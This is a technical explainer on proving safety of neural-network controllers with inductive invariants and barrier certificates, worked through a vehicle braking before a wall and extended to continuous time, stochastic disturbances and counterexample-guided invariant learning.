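# Runtime safety invariants for learned controllers and their independent verification

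## What a safety invariant is

A safety invariant is a set of safe states that a controlled system never leaves once inside. A system that starts in the set therefore stays safe for as long as it runs, and proving this doesn't require computing its path over time. Computer scientists developed the idea in the 1960s to prove programs correct. Control theory has its own version, which dates back to the 1940s, and researchers from both fields now apply the idea to machines controlled by neural networks.

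The *state* of a system is the list of numbers that, together with the next action, determines what can happen next. For a vehicle, this might be position and speed. A *learned controller* is a neural network, trained on data or by trial and error, that maps the state to an action. The *dynamics model* is the set of equations, or the simulator, that gives the next state for each state and action. The controller and the system together form the *closed loop*, in which the controller reads the state x and picks an action a = π(x), the system moves to x′ = f(x, a), and the cycle repeats. A run may begin in any of the *initial states* and must never enter any of the *unsafe states*. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2023) defines a state as *reachable* if some run from an initial state arrives at it. The system is safe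 if no reachable state is unsafe.

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, shows why a safety claim must cover the closed loop of controller and aircraft. Engineers compressed its large rule table into 45 small neural networks, which take the distance and angle to an intruder, its heading and both speeds, among other inputs, and output one of five turn advisories. Most of the later analysis proved facts about the networks alone, for instance that they command a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and closing. Such a fact doesn't establish how the aircraft responds to the turn or what the network will advise a second later. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop instead. They started the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart and defined a state as unsafe if the horizontal distance was less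 than 500 feet and there was no vertical separation. They found collisions even assuming perfect sensors, instant compliance with every advisory and an intruder that only flies straight. Tools for analysing the network alone are still more mature than those for the closed loop. *Closing the Loop* (2026) examines whether a single scalable framework can handle both kinds of analysis.

Testing cannot establish that an invariant always holds, because it tries too few states. The ACAS Xu networks have five continuous inputs. A grid with 100 values for each input would have ten billion points per network and still leave the states between them untested. The Stanford thesis *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* says that road tests and scripted simulation scenarios do not scale to complex systems and may miss failures that nobody foresaw. It adds that formal proof does not scale to large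 autonomous systems either, and uses more sophisticated sampling instead. Training on sampled states has the same limitation. *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (Davydov, 2025) notes that engineers often penalise instability at sampled states during training, which typically guarantees nothing about the regions away from those samples.

### A vehicle and a wall

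Take a vehicle that drives towards a wall. Its state is (d, v), the distance d to the wall and the speed v, where v runs from 0 to 3 and both are integers. In each step

d′ = d − v
v′ = v + a, with 0 and 3 as lower and upper limits

and the action a is −1, 0 or +1. The vehicle starts at d ≥ 10, at any speed. A crash is any state with d below 0. The trained controller brakes (a = −1) whenever d ≤ 9, and at d ≥ 10 it may do anything. That last clause is loose on purpose: it stands for a network about which one has established a single fact, that it brakes near the wall. A state at d ≥ 10 can therefore have several possible successors, and a claim about safety has to hold for all of them.

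Even here, tests can miss a flaw. Suppose training had left one flaw, so that the network holds its speed at (7, 3). The vehicle then moves to (4, 3), brakes to (1, 2), and goes through the wall on the next step, reaching (−1, 1). But it can reach (7, 3) only from (10, 3), by not braking there. A thousand test drives that happen to miss that combination will all end without a crash.

Without the flaw, the vehicle never crashes, so the statement d ≥ 0 is true on every run. The vehicle covers at most 3 units per step, so when it first drops below d = 10, it is at d = 7 or more. From then on it brakes, and in the worst case it passes through (7, 3), (4, 2) and (2, 1) and stops at (1, 0), one unit short of the wall.

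We can't prove this one step at a time by showing that every state with d ≥ 0 leads to another state with d ≥ 0, because some don't. The state (1, 3) satisfies d ≥ 0, but the controller brakes and the next state is (−2, 2). No run ever visits (1, 3), but the condition d ≥ 0 does not exclude it, and a one-step argument assumes only that condition. So d ≥ 0 is an invariant in the weak sense, true of all reachable states, but not an *inductive* invariant.

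### The three conditions

A set of states I is an inductive invariant of the closed loop if it meets three conditions.

1. **Start:** every initial state is in I.
2. **Safety:** no unsafe state is in I.
3. **Step:** if x is in I, then every state x′ to which the closed loop can move from x in one step is also in I.

A short induction proves that these three conditions suffice. Let x₀, x₁, x₂, … be any run. The start condition puts x₀ in I. If xₖ is in I, the step condition puts xₖ₊₁ in I. Hence every state of the run is in I, and by the safety condition none of them is unsafe. The run can be of any length, but the step condition only requires checking a single step from every state in I. Zhou and Tripakis call the step condition the most important of the three and often the hardest to check, since it is the one that involves the network and the dynamics together.

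To prove d ≥ 0 for the vehicle, then, one has to claim something stronger, which shuts out states like (1, 3). The claim

d ≥ v(v + 1)/2

does this. The right-hand side is v + (v − 1) + … + 1, the distance the vehicle still covers if it brakes from now on.

| Speed v | Smallest d in the set | State after one braking step from there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 1 | 1 | (0, 0) |
| 2 | 3 | (1, 1) |
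| 3 | 6 | (3, 2) |

The start condition holds because d ≥ 10 at the start and v(v + 1)/2 is never more than 6. The safety condition holds because d is at least v(v + 1)/2, which is never negative. The step condition needs two cases because the controller has two regimes.

*d ≤ 9.* The controller brakes. If v ≥ 1, the new speed is v − 1, and the set demands a distance of at least (v − 1)v/2 at that speed. The new distance is d − v, and since d ≥ v(v + 1)/2,

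d − v ≥ v(v + 1)/2 − v = v(v − 1)/2,

which is exactly enough. If v = 0, the vehicle stands still and stays where it was.

When *d* ≥ 10, the braking rule does not apply and the controller may do anything. The speed is at most 3, so *d′* ≥ 7. The minimum distance for membership in the set is at most 6 at any speed, so the new state is in the set.

The proof uses the network only in the first case, which covers 30 states. It assumes that the network outputs −1 in all of them, which must be verified separately.

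The set is larger than necessary. It contains (6, 3), which no run visits. The vehicle cannot reach that state from d ≥ 10 because it cannot get below 7 in one step, or from d ≤ 9 because it brakes and so cannot arrive at speed 3. An inductive invariant may include unvisited states as long as the step condition holds there too, so a one-line formula can replace an exact list of reachable states. The set cannot be extended, however, because from each of the ten states outside it with d ≥ 0, the vehicle hits the wall even though it brakes all the way.

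We can also write the set as the states where a function is nonnegative, here h(d, v) = d − v(v + 1)/2. A function that defines an invariant this way is a *certificate* if it comes with stated conditions that prove the property when they hold. A certificate for safety is a *barrier function*. The value of h also measures how much room is left, with h(7, 3) = 1 and h(1, 3) = −5.

### From program loops to barrier certificates

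The step condition comes from the study of programs. *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019) begins its history with a 1949 talk in which Alan Turing proposed that programmers write down assertions that a checker can verify one by one. Turing did not state invariants for the loops in his example. In *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, Floyd (1967) developed a formal method from the idea, which he credited to Perlis and Gorn. One attaches a proposition to each connection in a program's flowchart, shows for each command that if the proposition before it is true, the one after it is too, and extends this to whole executions by induction on the number of commands executed. Floyd defined a counterexample as values of the variables for which the proposition is true before a command and false after it. The state (1, 3) is a counterexample to d ≥ 0 in this sense.

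Two years later Tony Hoare put the rule into the form that programmers still learn. If the body of a loop preserves a statement P whenever the loop's test is true, and P is true before the loop starts, then P is true when the loop ends. His example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. As long as y ≤ r, the program subtracts y from the remainder r and adds 1 to the quotient q. Each pass preserves the loop invariant x = r + y·q, because (r − y) + y·(q + 1) = r + y·q. Apt and Olderog call finding this invariant essential for the proof. The calculation for the braking vehicle works the same way, but a control loop may never end, so we care about what holds during the loop rather than at its exit.

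The control-theory line is older. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces it to Nagumo, who in the 1940s gave conditions under which a system in continuous motion cannot leave a set. Others rediscovered these conditions more than once. The two lines met when engineers had to verify hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches, as when digital software controls a physical machine. For these systems, *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004) proposed a function of the state whose zero level separates the unsafe region from every trajectory that begins in an initial state. With the sign convention used for h above (the paper uses the opposite), h must be negative at every unsafe state and at least 0 at every initial state. The remaining condition for a sudden switch is the same as the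 vehicle's step condition, that if h ≥ 0 before the jump, then h ≥ 0 after it. Continuous motion instead needs a condition on the rate of change of h. The method was attractive because engineers did not have to compute reachable sets, which virtually all earlier methods for hybrid systems required.

### Every proof is about a model

The induction for the vehicle is valid, but it covers only the two equations, which a real vehicle may not obey. Suppose the distance sensor always reads one unit too high. The controller then brakes only at a true distance of 8 or less, so a vehicle at (9, 3) may hold its speed and arrive at (6, 3). The set is still inductive, but there is no margin for further error. If the sensor reads two units too high, a vehicle at (8, 3) may continue to (5, 3), which is outside the set, and crash.

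*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) applies the same structure to a neural network that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. It proves by induction over the doses that the concentration in the blood never exceeds a limit C_safe. If the concentration at a decision is c, the network has to choose a dose whose own peak adds at most C_safe − c. The earlier doses are past their peaks by then, so the total stays within the limit until the next decision. The theorem covers any number of doses, but it assumes that the body is one well-mixed compartment that absorbs and clears the drug at given rates. Sirman and colleagues chose this model over more accurate ones for tractability. A patient whose kidneys clear the drug more slowly than the assumed rate falls outside the theorem. The theorem also counts only the doses that the controller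 gives, so it leaves out any vancomycin that was in the blood before treatment.

How much one should trust a model depends on how it was obtained. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) distinguishes models built from first principles with every part known from those with imprecise parameters or hidden variables. It notes that more data can reduce this kind of uncertainty but cannot remove outside disturbances. A proof can allow for both, for instance by requiring the step condition to hold for every parameter value in a range, but this makes the invariant smaller or harder to find. The proof still covers only the specified range.

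### Finding, proving and checking

The work divides into three tasks, and it pays to keep them apart because they need different kinds of trust.

A candidate invariant can come from an engineer's intuition, a search, or a second neural network fitted to sampled states. The method for finding it doesn't have to be reliable, because a bad candidate only wastes time if the proof step that follows is *sound*, meaning that it never accepts a false claim as long as its stated assumptions hold. Abate's programme, for example, trains a network on samples to serve as the certificate, then uses a solver to check whether the conditions hold on the full model.

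A proof of the invariant must cover every state, including those far from any sample, and this is hard in itself. Prajna and Jadbabaie warned that constructing a barrier certificate is generally not easy and that even confirming a given one is hard.

Checking the invariant in operation concerns one state at a time, the current one, and is the only task that uses measurements from the real machine. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) trained a network to balance an inverted pendulum, but the verifiers they tried were ineffective for such a controller over an unlimited run. They therefore searched for a simple linear controller that imitates the network and proved an invariant for that controller. Because this proof does not carry over to the network, software checks each action the network proposes during operation.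 It allows the action if the next state stays inside the invariant and otherwise substitutes the linear controller's action. In their pendulum simulations, the software never had to intervene.

The check has to be applied one step ahead. In the example of the vehicle with the flawed network, the network proposes holding speed at (7, 3). This leads to (4, 3), which is outside the set because speed 3 requires a distance of 6. Braking instead leads to (4, 2), which is inside. If the check detected a violation only after the vehicle had left the set, it would do so at (4, 3), where even full braking can't stop the vehicle before the wall.

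## Choosing the form of guarantee

The proof for the vehicle and the wall uses discrete time, covers one controller and one step ahead, and involves no probabilities. An engineer can choose differently on each of these points, but has to choose before searching for an invariant, because the choices determine which conditions the invariant must meet and what a successful proof guarantees.

### Continuous time

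Let the same vehicle move continuously. Its distance d to the wall shrinks at rate v, its speed changes at rate a, and its brakes can take off at most b units of speed per second. From speed v it needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, so

h(d, v) = d − v²/(2b)

is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. With d = 20, v = 10 and b = 5, the vehicle needs 10 units to stop and h is 10. This is an instance of a general recipe that Ames and colleagues describe: choose an emergency manoeuvre, and let h(x) be the smallest safety margin that the system would reach if it carried out the manoeuvre from x.

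The proof now depends on the rate of change of h, which is

dh/dt = −v − (v/b)·a.

Under full braking, a = −b, so dh/dt = −v + v = 0. The remaining distance shrinks exactly as fast as the stopping distance.

Nagumo's condition concerns only the boundary of the set: dh/dt ≥ 0 wherever h = 0. That can suffice for a proof, but a controller also needs to know what to do before it reaches the boundary. Requiring dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere in the set would be much too strict, since a moving vehicle would then have to brake fully at any distance from the wall. The usual condition is

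dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0 at every state in the set,

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Deep inside the set α(h) is large and h may fall quickly. At the boundary α(h) is zero and h may not fall at all.

The simplest choice is α(h) = γh for a positive constant γ. Then h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−γt), so h can approach zero but never reaches it. At d = 20 and v = 10, the condition is a ≤ 5(γ − 1). With γ = 0.5 the vehicle must brake at 2.5 or harder, with γ = 1 it may coast, and with γ = 2 it may accelerate at up to 5. At h = 0 all three values require full braking. The choice of α therefore affects how long the controller can delay braking, but not the invariant.

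The theorem requires that the controller's output not change abruptly with the state (formally, that it be Lipschitz continuous) and that the gradient of h not vanish on the boundary. Without the gradient condition, h can pass the test even though the system leaves the safe set. For example, a point moving left at speed 1 leaves the safe set x ≥ 0. The function h = x³ describes this set correctly, and its rate of change, −3x², is zero at x = 0, so it passes the boundary test. It also satisfies the full condition with α(h) = 3h^(2/3). *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (2018) avoids the problem by requiring dh/dt > 0 wherever h = 0, which is impossible if the gradient is zero there. However, this strict inequality also rules out the vehicle's h, for which full braking gives exactly zero.

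Ames and colleagues point out that the condition with α helps a system recover from noise. If noise pushes the system slightly outside the set, α(h) is negative, so a controller that still meets the condition makes h rise and brings the system back. This works only if the actuators can make dh/dt positive. The vehicle's actuators can't, so it can't recover once it has too little room to stop.

### One controller or any safe action

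The step condition for a set I comes in two versions that look alike:

for every x in I, the state f(x, π(x)) is in I;

for every x in I, there is an available action a such that f(x, a) is in I.

The first is about one network π, while the second doesn't involve a network. A function h that defines a set of the second kind is a *control barrier function*. In continuous time, it must satisfy dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0 at every state for the best available action.

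Retraining replaces π, which invalidates a proof of the first version, although the start and safety conditions still hold because they do not involve π. A control barrier function remains valid after retraining as long as the dynamics and the available actions stay the same. A physical change such as worn brakes would invalidate it.

After the network is retrained, the control barrier function still shows that a safe action exists, but the new network may not choose it. The function determines which actions are permitted at each state, and Ames and colleagues prove that any Lipschitz controller that always picks from them is safe. Someone still has to establish that the new network does so, or check each action in operation. Alternatively, as Abate describes, one can discard the learned action and compute a permitted one by solving an optimisation problem over the possible inputs. This takes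 little computation when the action enters the dynamics linearly, as it does for the vehicle, because the barrier condition is then linear in the action too. For other dynamics, it may take too long for a fast control loop.

The vehicle's proof suggests a middle course, since it only requires the network to brake in 30 states. The proof holds for any retrained network that does so, so after retraining the engineer only needs to repeat those 30 evaluations. A network that holds its speed at (7, 3) would fail this check, although the set would still be invariant in the second sense, because braking from any state in it leads to another state in it. For safety cases that have to cover several versions of a controller, this kind of proof seems the best choice, because it requires little of the network and is easy to recheck.

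### Induction over several steps

One can also keep d ≥ 0, rather than strengthen it to d ≥ v(v + 1)/2, and use *k-induction*. The step condition then requires only that if k consecutive states satisfy the statement, the next one does too, but the start condition must cover the first k states of every run.

For the vehicle, k = 4 is enough. From any state with d ≥ 0 outside the earlier invariant, the vehicle brakes, loses one unit of speed per step and hits the wall within three steps. The longest such path is (5, 3), (2, 2), (0, 1) and then (−1, 0). It contains three good states before the crash, so k = 3 fails, but no such path contains four. The first four states of every run also satisfy d ≥ 0. This completes the proof without the need to find the formula v(v + 1)/2.

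Looking at more steps can allow a simpler certificate, which matters when a small neural network has to represent it, but it does not make more systems provable. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) state in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* that, for every k, a k-inductive certificate exists exactly when the system is safe. A system with a certificate for k = 4 therefore also has one for k = 1, but it may be a much more complicated function.

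Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, use a variant that tolerates small losses. With the sign convention for h used here (the paper uses the opposite), and a tolerance ε, their conditions are:

1. h ≥ 0 at every initial state.
2. h < −(k − 1)ε at every unsafe state.
3. From any state with h ≥ −(k − 1)ε, one step lowers h by at most ε.
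4. From any state with h ≥ 0, h is at least as high after k steps as before.

A run starts with h ≥ 0, and the fourth condition ensures that h ≥ 0 again every k steps. Between those steps, h can fall by at most (k − 1)ε, which is not enough to reach an unsafe state.

In Wooding and colleagues' main case study, which has two state variables and uses k = 2 and ε = 0.1, a network with one hidden layer of four nodes was enough. A solver rejected the first candidate, but the second passed after they added 20 points near the counterexample and retrained. The same function fails the ordinary conditions for k = 1. They conclude that only the relaxed conditions gave them a valid solution, but the failure shows only that this function needs k = 2. If the system is safe, the equivalence that Alavi and colleagues state implies that some one-step certificate exists.

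The extra steps make verification harder because the solver needs a formula for the state after k steps, which contains k copies of the dynamics and, if the controller is a network, k copies of the network. Any error in the dynamics model can grow from copy to copy. Alavi and colleagues report that a larger k let them divide the state space more coarsely, but storing the intermediate values took a lot of memory, so they derived a form of the conditions that needs less memory. They used it to certify a traffic model with 1,000 state variables and k = 50,000 in about nine minutes. That result also depends on the model being monotone, which means that larger states and inputs always lead to larger next states.

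The variant with tolerance also makes runtime checks harder. It allows h to fall below 0 and recover, so an alarm at h < 0 would go off in runs that the proof covers. Moving the threshold to −(k − 1)ε is not quite right either, because a state with negative h is covered only if the run had h ≥ 0 fewer than k steps earlier. The monitor therefore needs some recent history, whereas for an ordinary invariant it needs only the current state.

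### Random disturbances

Engineers often model wind or sensor noise with a normal distribution, under which a disturbance of any size is possible. Such noise can push the system out of any bounded set in a single step, so no bounded set is an invariant. Engineers can still prove a bound on the probability of failure.

A *stochastic barrier* is a function B of the state with three properties, given here as in Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*:

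1. B(x) ≥ 0 at every state.
2. B(x) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state.
3. From every safe state x, the average of B over the possible next states is at most B(x).

For the proof, one imagines that a run freezes as soon as it becomes unsafe, which is why the third condition concerns only safe states. It then follows that

P(always safe) ≥ 1 − B(x₀),

where x₀ is the initial state. Suppose B(x₀) = 0.01, and picture 10,000 runs from x₀. Their values of B add up to 100 at the start. The total cannot rise on average, and no run can push it down by going negative. Each run that becomes unsafe freezes with a value of at least 1, so on average at most 100 of the 10,000 can do so. The probability of staying safe is therefore at least 99%. Probabilists call a process that does not rise on average a *supermartingale*, and this bound on its ever reaching a high value is Ville's inequality.

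A small example shows both the strength of the bound and its limits. A robot stands n units from a ledge, and n = 0 is unsafe. In each step it moves one unit away with probability 2/3 and one unit closer with probability 1/3. Take B(n) = (1/2)ⁿ. The average after one step is

(2/3)·(1/2)ⁿ⁺¹ + (1/3)·(1/2)ⁿ⁻¹ = (1/2)ⁿ,

so the third condition holds with equality. From n = 7 the robot stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − 1/128, or 99.2%.

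If a wall behind the robot at n = 20 keeps it in place when it tries to move further away, the average of B rises at the wall by (1/3)·(1/2)²⁰, about 0.0000003, and the third condition fails. No other B can restore the guarantee, because a robot confined to 20 positions will eventually take enough steps in a row towards the ledge to reach it. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point for systems with normally distributed disturbances and a bounded safe set. Almost every run eventually leaves such a set, so the guaranteed probability of staying in it forever is zero.

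For a finite number of steps the proof can be saved. If B may rise on average by at most c per step, the probability of becoming unsafe within T steps is at most B(x₀) + cT, a result that *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) uses for finite missions. For the robot with the wall, starting at n = 7 and taking ten steps per second, this gives:

| Steps | Running time | Guaranteed probability of staying safe |
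|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 98.9% |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 96.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 28 hours | 67.4% |
| 10,000,000 | 12 days | none |

For most physical machines, a safety probability is of little use without a running time, since "99% safe" may refer to only a few minutes. The figures are also only lower bounds, and the exact probability of staying safe may be much higher. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) explains that barrier certificates are attractive because they avoid an exhaustive computation of that exact probability. A guarantee over unlimited time is still possible for systems that become less likely to fail as time passes. *Unbounded-Time Safety Verification of Stochastic Differential Dynamics* (2020) bounds the probability of failure after a certain time by a quantity that shrinks exponentially, then treats the period before that time as a finite-time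 problem.

Requiring the deterministic condition to hold only on average does not guarantee that a stochastic system stays safe with probability 1. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) claimed that it does in continuous time, provided the average rate of change of h is always at least −h. Several other papers had used this theorem by the time *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refuted it with a simple example. Let x follow Brownian motion, a continuous random walk without drift, and let h = x. The average rate of change is 0, which is at least −x whenever x is positive, so the condition holds. But a Brownian motion that starts at zero has a 50% chance of being negative, and therefore unsafe, at any later time. A corrected condition, also derived by So and colleagues, does give probability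 1, but it requires the push back towards safety to grow without limit near the boundary, which no real motor or brake can deliver.

### Errors in stating the conditions

A solver can confirm that the conditions hold as written, but the person who writes them is responsible for choosing the right ones. A few mistakes in that choice are common.

The proof may assume that the system stays inside the region that the model covers. Wooding and colleagues assume this in their theorem, and in the case study the region is the square where both coordinates lie between −2 and 2. But the system can leave this square. A single step from (2, 2) takes the first coordinate to about 2.30, and the run from (1.5, −1), a corner of the initial region, leaves after about a dozen steps. The solver checked the conditions only inside the square, so the proof no longer applies once a run leaves it. The run from (1.5,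 −1) continues away from the unsafe region, but the certificate does not establish that. One can either treat everything outside the modelled region as unsafe, which makes the invariant smaller, or claim safety only until the system leaves the region.

"For all actions" and "for some action" are easy to confuse because they are written with nearly the same symbols. Alavi and colleagues define both versions. A system is *safely controllable* if some sequence of control inputs keeps it safe, and *robustly safe* if it stays safe under every sequence of disturbances. Published definitions are often less careful. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) write the barrier condition with an action u but do not specify whether it must hold for every u, for some u or for the controller's choice. In *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates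 for Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026) take the best case over all actions but then insert the fixed controller's action into the formula, which leaves nothing to choose. Their training constraints make clear that they mean the fixed controller. A reader who implemented the definition for "some action" instead would approve the flawed network that holds its speed at (7, 3), because braking there would have been safe. With disturbances, the order of "for some" and "for all" also matters. The controller must have one action that works for every disturbance. A condition that only requires a suitable action for each disturbance assumes that the controller can observe the disturbance before it acts.

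Controllers read their sensors at intervals and hold each action until the next reading, so a continuous-time condition that holds at every reading can fail in between. For the earlier vehicle at d = 20 and v = 10, the condition with γ = 2 permits an acceleration of 5. If the controller holds this for half a second, the vehicle reaches d = 14.375 and v = 12.5, and h drops from 10 to −1.25, so even full braking can no longer prevent a crash. Designers can avoid this by adding a margin that covers the largest possible fall in h during one interval, or by proving that every state the system can reach before the next reading is safe. A discrete-time proof covers only the states at each step, so it can miss a collision between steps. At speed 3, the vehicle in the first example moves from d = 7 to d = 4 in one step, and if a pedestrian stands at d = 5, the collision does not appear in any state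 of the run.

The unsafe set may also omit a real hazard, in which case the machine can do harm even though all the conditions hold. For the vehicle, only d < 0 counts as unsafe, so the proof allows an emergency stop even if a lorry is following closely behind. The proof for the vancomycin controller shows only that the concentration stays below a limit, which would also be true if the controller never gave the drug. Cao, Wu and colleagues mention a drone in a warehouse whose floor plan changes over time. An unsafe set based on the old plan would omit a new shelf. Their runtime test might not detect this, because it checks whether B rises on average, while the shelf affects the condition that B be at least 1 at every unsafe state. To find such omissions, someone has to compare the unsafe set with the place where the machine will work.

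## Finding an invariant from counterexamples

The invariant for the braking vehicle came from the formula for stopping distance. Engineers rarely have such a formula for a learned controller, so they search for an invariant automatically. Many of these searches use two procedures. A *learner* proposes a candidate that fits the examples it has so far. A *teacher*, which has access to the full model, either accepts the candidate or returns a *counterexample*, which is a state, or a state and its successor, at which the candidate breaks one of the conditions. The learner adds the counterexample to its examples and tries again. This general scheme is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS).

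*ICE* (Garg, Löding and colleagues, 2014) presents a method for learning the invariants needed to verify program loops. The name stands for implications, counter-examples and examples. The learner has no access to the program and only has to fit a simple formula to a finite list of states. Garg and colleagues argue that a complicated program often has a much simpler invariant. The same can be true of a neural network. The vehicle's invariant, for example, contains none of the network's weights.

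### Three kinds of counterexample

Each of the three conditions on an invariant produces its own kind of counterexample.

- If the start condition fails, the teacher returns an initial state that the candidate leaves out. Every later candidate must contain this *positive* example. The candidate d ≥ 4v, for instance, leaves out (10, 3).
- If the safety condition fails, the teacher returns an unsafe state that the candidate contains. Every later candidate must leave out this *negative* example. The candidate d ≥ −v contains (−1, 1), which is behind the wall.
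- If the step condition fails, the teacher returns a pair x → x′ with x inside the candidate and x′ outside. This is an *implication*: any later candidate that contains x must also contain x′.

Earlier learning methods used only positive and negative examples, so the teacher had no way to know which label to give when a candidate failed the step condition. Take the candidate d ≥ 2v. It contains (6, 3), where the vehicle brakes and moves to (3, 2), which is outside the set. The learner could repair the candidate by removing (6, 3) or by adding (3, 2), and either repair can be right. The set d ≥ v(v + 1)/2 is an inductive invariant that contains both states, and d ≥ v(v + 1)/2 + 1 is one that contains neither. Labeling (6, 3) negative rules out the first set, and labeling (3, 2) positive rules out the second. If the learner's formulas can express only the set that was ruled out, the search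 can no longer succeed. Garg and colleagues say that teachers in many earlier algorithms "cheat" by picking one of the two labels arbitrarily, which can keep the search from ever converging.

They illustrate the problem with a program that scans an array of 100 entries and sets j to 1 when it finds a 1. The array has a 1 at some position p from 25 to 74. The desired invariant is that j = 1 once the counter i has passed p. A learner with labelled states from a few test runs might propose that j = 1 once i has passed 50, which fits all the labels. For p = 25, however, the state with i = 50 and j = 0 satisfies this guess, but its successor with i = 51 does not. No run visits either state, just as no run of the vehicle visits (1, 3), so more runs would not produce a label for them. The teacher can instead return the pair as an implication, without choosing a label for either state.

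Some systems need several invariants at once, for example one for each loop or component. *Horn-ICE Learning for Synthesizing Invariants and Contracts* (2017) extends the method to this case, and its introductory example has twelve invariants to learn together.

### The search on the braking vehicle

Suppose the learner may propose only formulas of the form d ≥ kv, where k is any real number. This restriction is called a *template*. The learner starts with k = 0 and two labelled states, the positive example (10, 3) and the negative example (−2, 2).

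| Candidate | Counterexample | Values of k still possible |
|---|---|---|
| d ≥ 0 | (1, 3) → (−2, 2) | 1/3 < k ≤ 10/3 |
| d ≥ 3v | (10, 3) → (7, 3) | 1/3 < k ≤ 7/3 |
| d ≥ 2v | (6, 3) → (3, 2) | 1/3 < k ≤ 3/2 or 2 < k ≤ 7/3 |
| d ≥ 3v/2 | (5, 3) → (2, 2) | 1/3 < k ≤ 1 or 2 < k ≤ 7/3 |
| d ≥ v | (3, 3) → (0, 2) | 2 < k ≤ 7/3 |
| d ≥ 7v/3 | (7, 3) → (4, 2) | none |

In the first row, (−2, 2) is already a negative example, so (1, 3) must also be excluded, and d ≥ kv excludes it only if k > 1/3. The upper limit is 10/3 because every candidate must contain the positive example (10, 3). In the second row, the state before the step is a positive example, so the set must also contain (7, 3), which requires k ≤ 7/3. In the third row, neither state is labelled. A candidate contains (6, 3) if k ≤ 2 and (3, 2) if k ≤ 3/2, so the implication rules out only 3/2 < k ≤ 2.

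After six rounds, no value of k is left. Since each counterexample is a fact about the vehicle, this proves that no formula of the form d ≥ kv is an inductive invariant. The vehicle is safe, so the problem is the template. Stopping distance grows roughly with the square of the speed, so a line steep enough for speed 3 requires too much distance at speed 2.

The learner therefore needs a larger template, such as d ≥ kv + mv². It can keep all six implications, because they describe the vehicle and not the template. Setting k = m = 1/2 gives d ≥ v(v + 1)/2. This set excludes (1, 3), (5, 3) and (3, 3), and it contains both states of each of the other three pairs. The teacher finds no further counterexample, since the earlier proof shows that this set meets all three conditions.

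Tools can enlarge the template automatically. *Learning Invariants using Decision Trees and Implication Counterexamples* (Garg, Neider and colleagues) uses a learner called ICE-DT, which sorts states by a series of yes-or-no tests such as "is d at least 6?". If the available tests can't separate the examples, ICE-DT allows tests with larger constants. In *Data-driven Numerical Invariant Synthesis with Automatic Generation of Attributes*, Bouajjani, Boutglay and Habermehl (2022) point out that listing every possible test this way becomes computationally intensive. They instead draw convex shapes around the positive examples, avoiding the negative ones and respecting the implications, and use the edges of these shapes as the new tests.

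### When the loop ends

The search on the vehicle ended because the counterexamples happened to cover every value of k. *Abstract Learning Frameworks for Synthesis* (Löding, Madhusudan and Neider, 2015) gives general conditions under which a search must succeed. The learner must be *consistent*, proposing only candidates that fit all its examples. The teacher must make *progress*, so that each counterexample rules out the current candidate, and must be *honest*, so that no counterexample rules out a genuine invariant. Together, these conditions ensure that the learner never proposes the same set twice.

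If there are only finitely many candidates and one of them is an invariant, the search must therefore find it, and it need not try them all. *Invariant Synthesis for Incomplete Verification Engines* (2017) notes that n given statements joined by "and" form 2ⁿ candidates, but some learners need at most n + 1 rounds. These learners start with all n statements and drop those that a counterexample shows to be too strict. For the vehicle, one could supply the statements "d ≥ 1" to "d ≥ 10" separately for each of the four speeds. These 40 statements have about a trillion combinations, many of them equivalent, but such a learner needs at most 41 rounds.

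Even with infinitely many candidates, the learner will find an invariant if the template can express one and the learner always proposes a simplest candidate that fits the counterexamples so far. The complexity measure must put only finitely many candidates at or below any level. If T is an invariant that the template can express, an honest teacher never rules it out, so the learner never proposes anything more complex than T. Only finitely many candidates are that simple and the learner never repeats one, so it must eventually propose an invariant.

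Without such a measure, the search may never end. Suppose a learner for the vehicle always proposes the smallest box around the positive examples. If the largest distance in those examples is 12, the teacher can return (13, 3), then (14, 3), and so on, because the vehicle may start at any distance from 10 upwards. Bouajjani and colleagues describe this as a common problem with candidates that fit the examples too closely. They use decision trees partly because these tend to discard unnecessary bounds.

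A search that is guaranteed to end can still take too many rounds to be useful, so *Complexity and Information in Invariant Inference* (2019) measures a learner by the number of rounds it needs with the least helpful teacher. This number is unknown for most neural certificates because training may fail to fit all the examples, the weights have far too many possible values to try them all, and the teacher may run out of time.

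### Training a neural certificate

If the certificate h is itself a neural network, the learner adjusts its weights to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how badly h violates the conditions on a set of sampled states. Each condition contributes one term:

- start: max(0, −h(x)), averaged over sampled initial states
- safety: max(0, h(x) + m), averaged over sampled unsafe states
- step: max(0, −h(x′)), averaged over sampled states with h(x) ≥ 0, where x′ = f(x, π(x))

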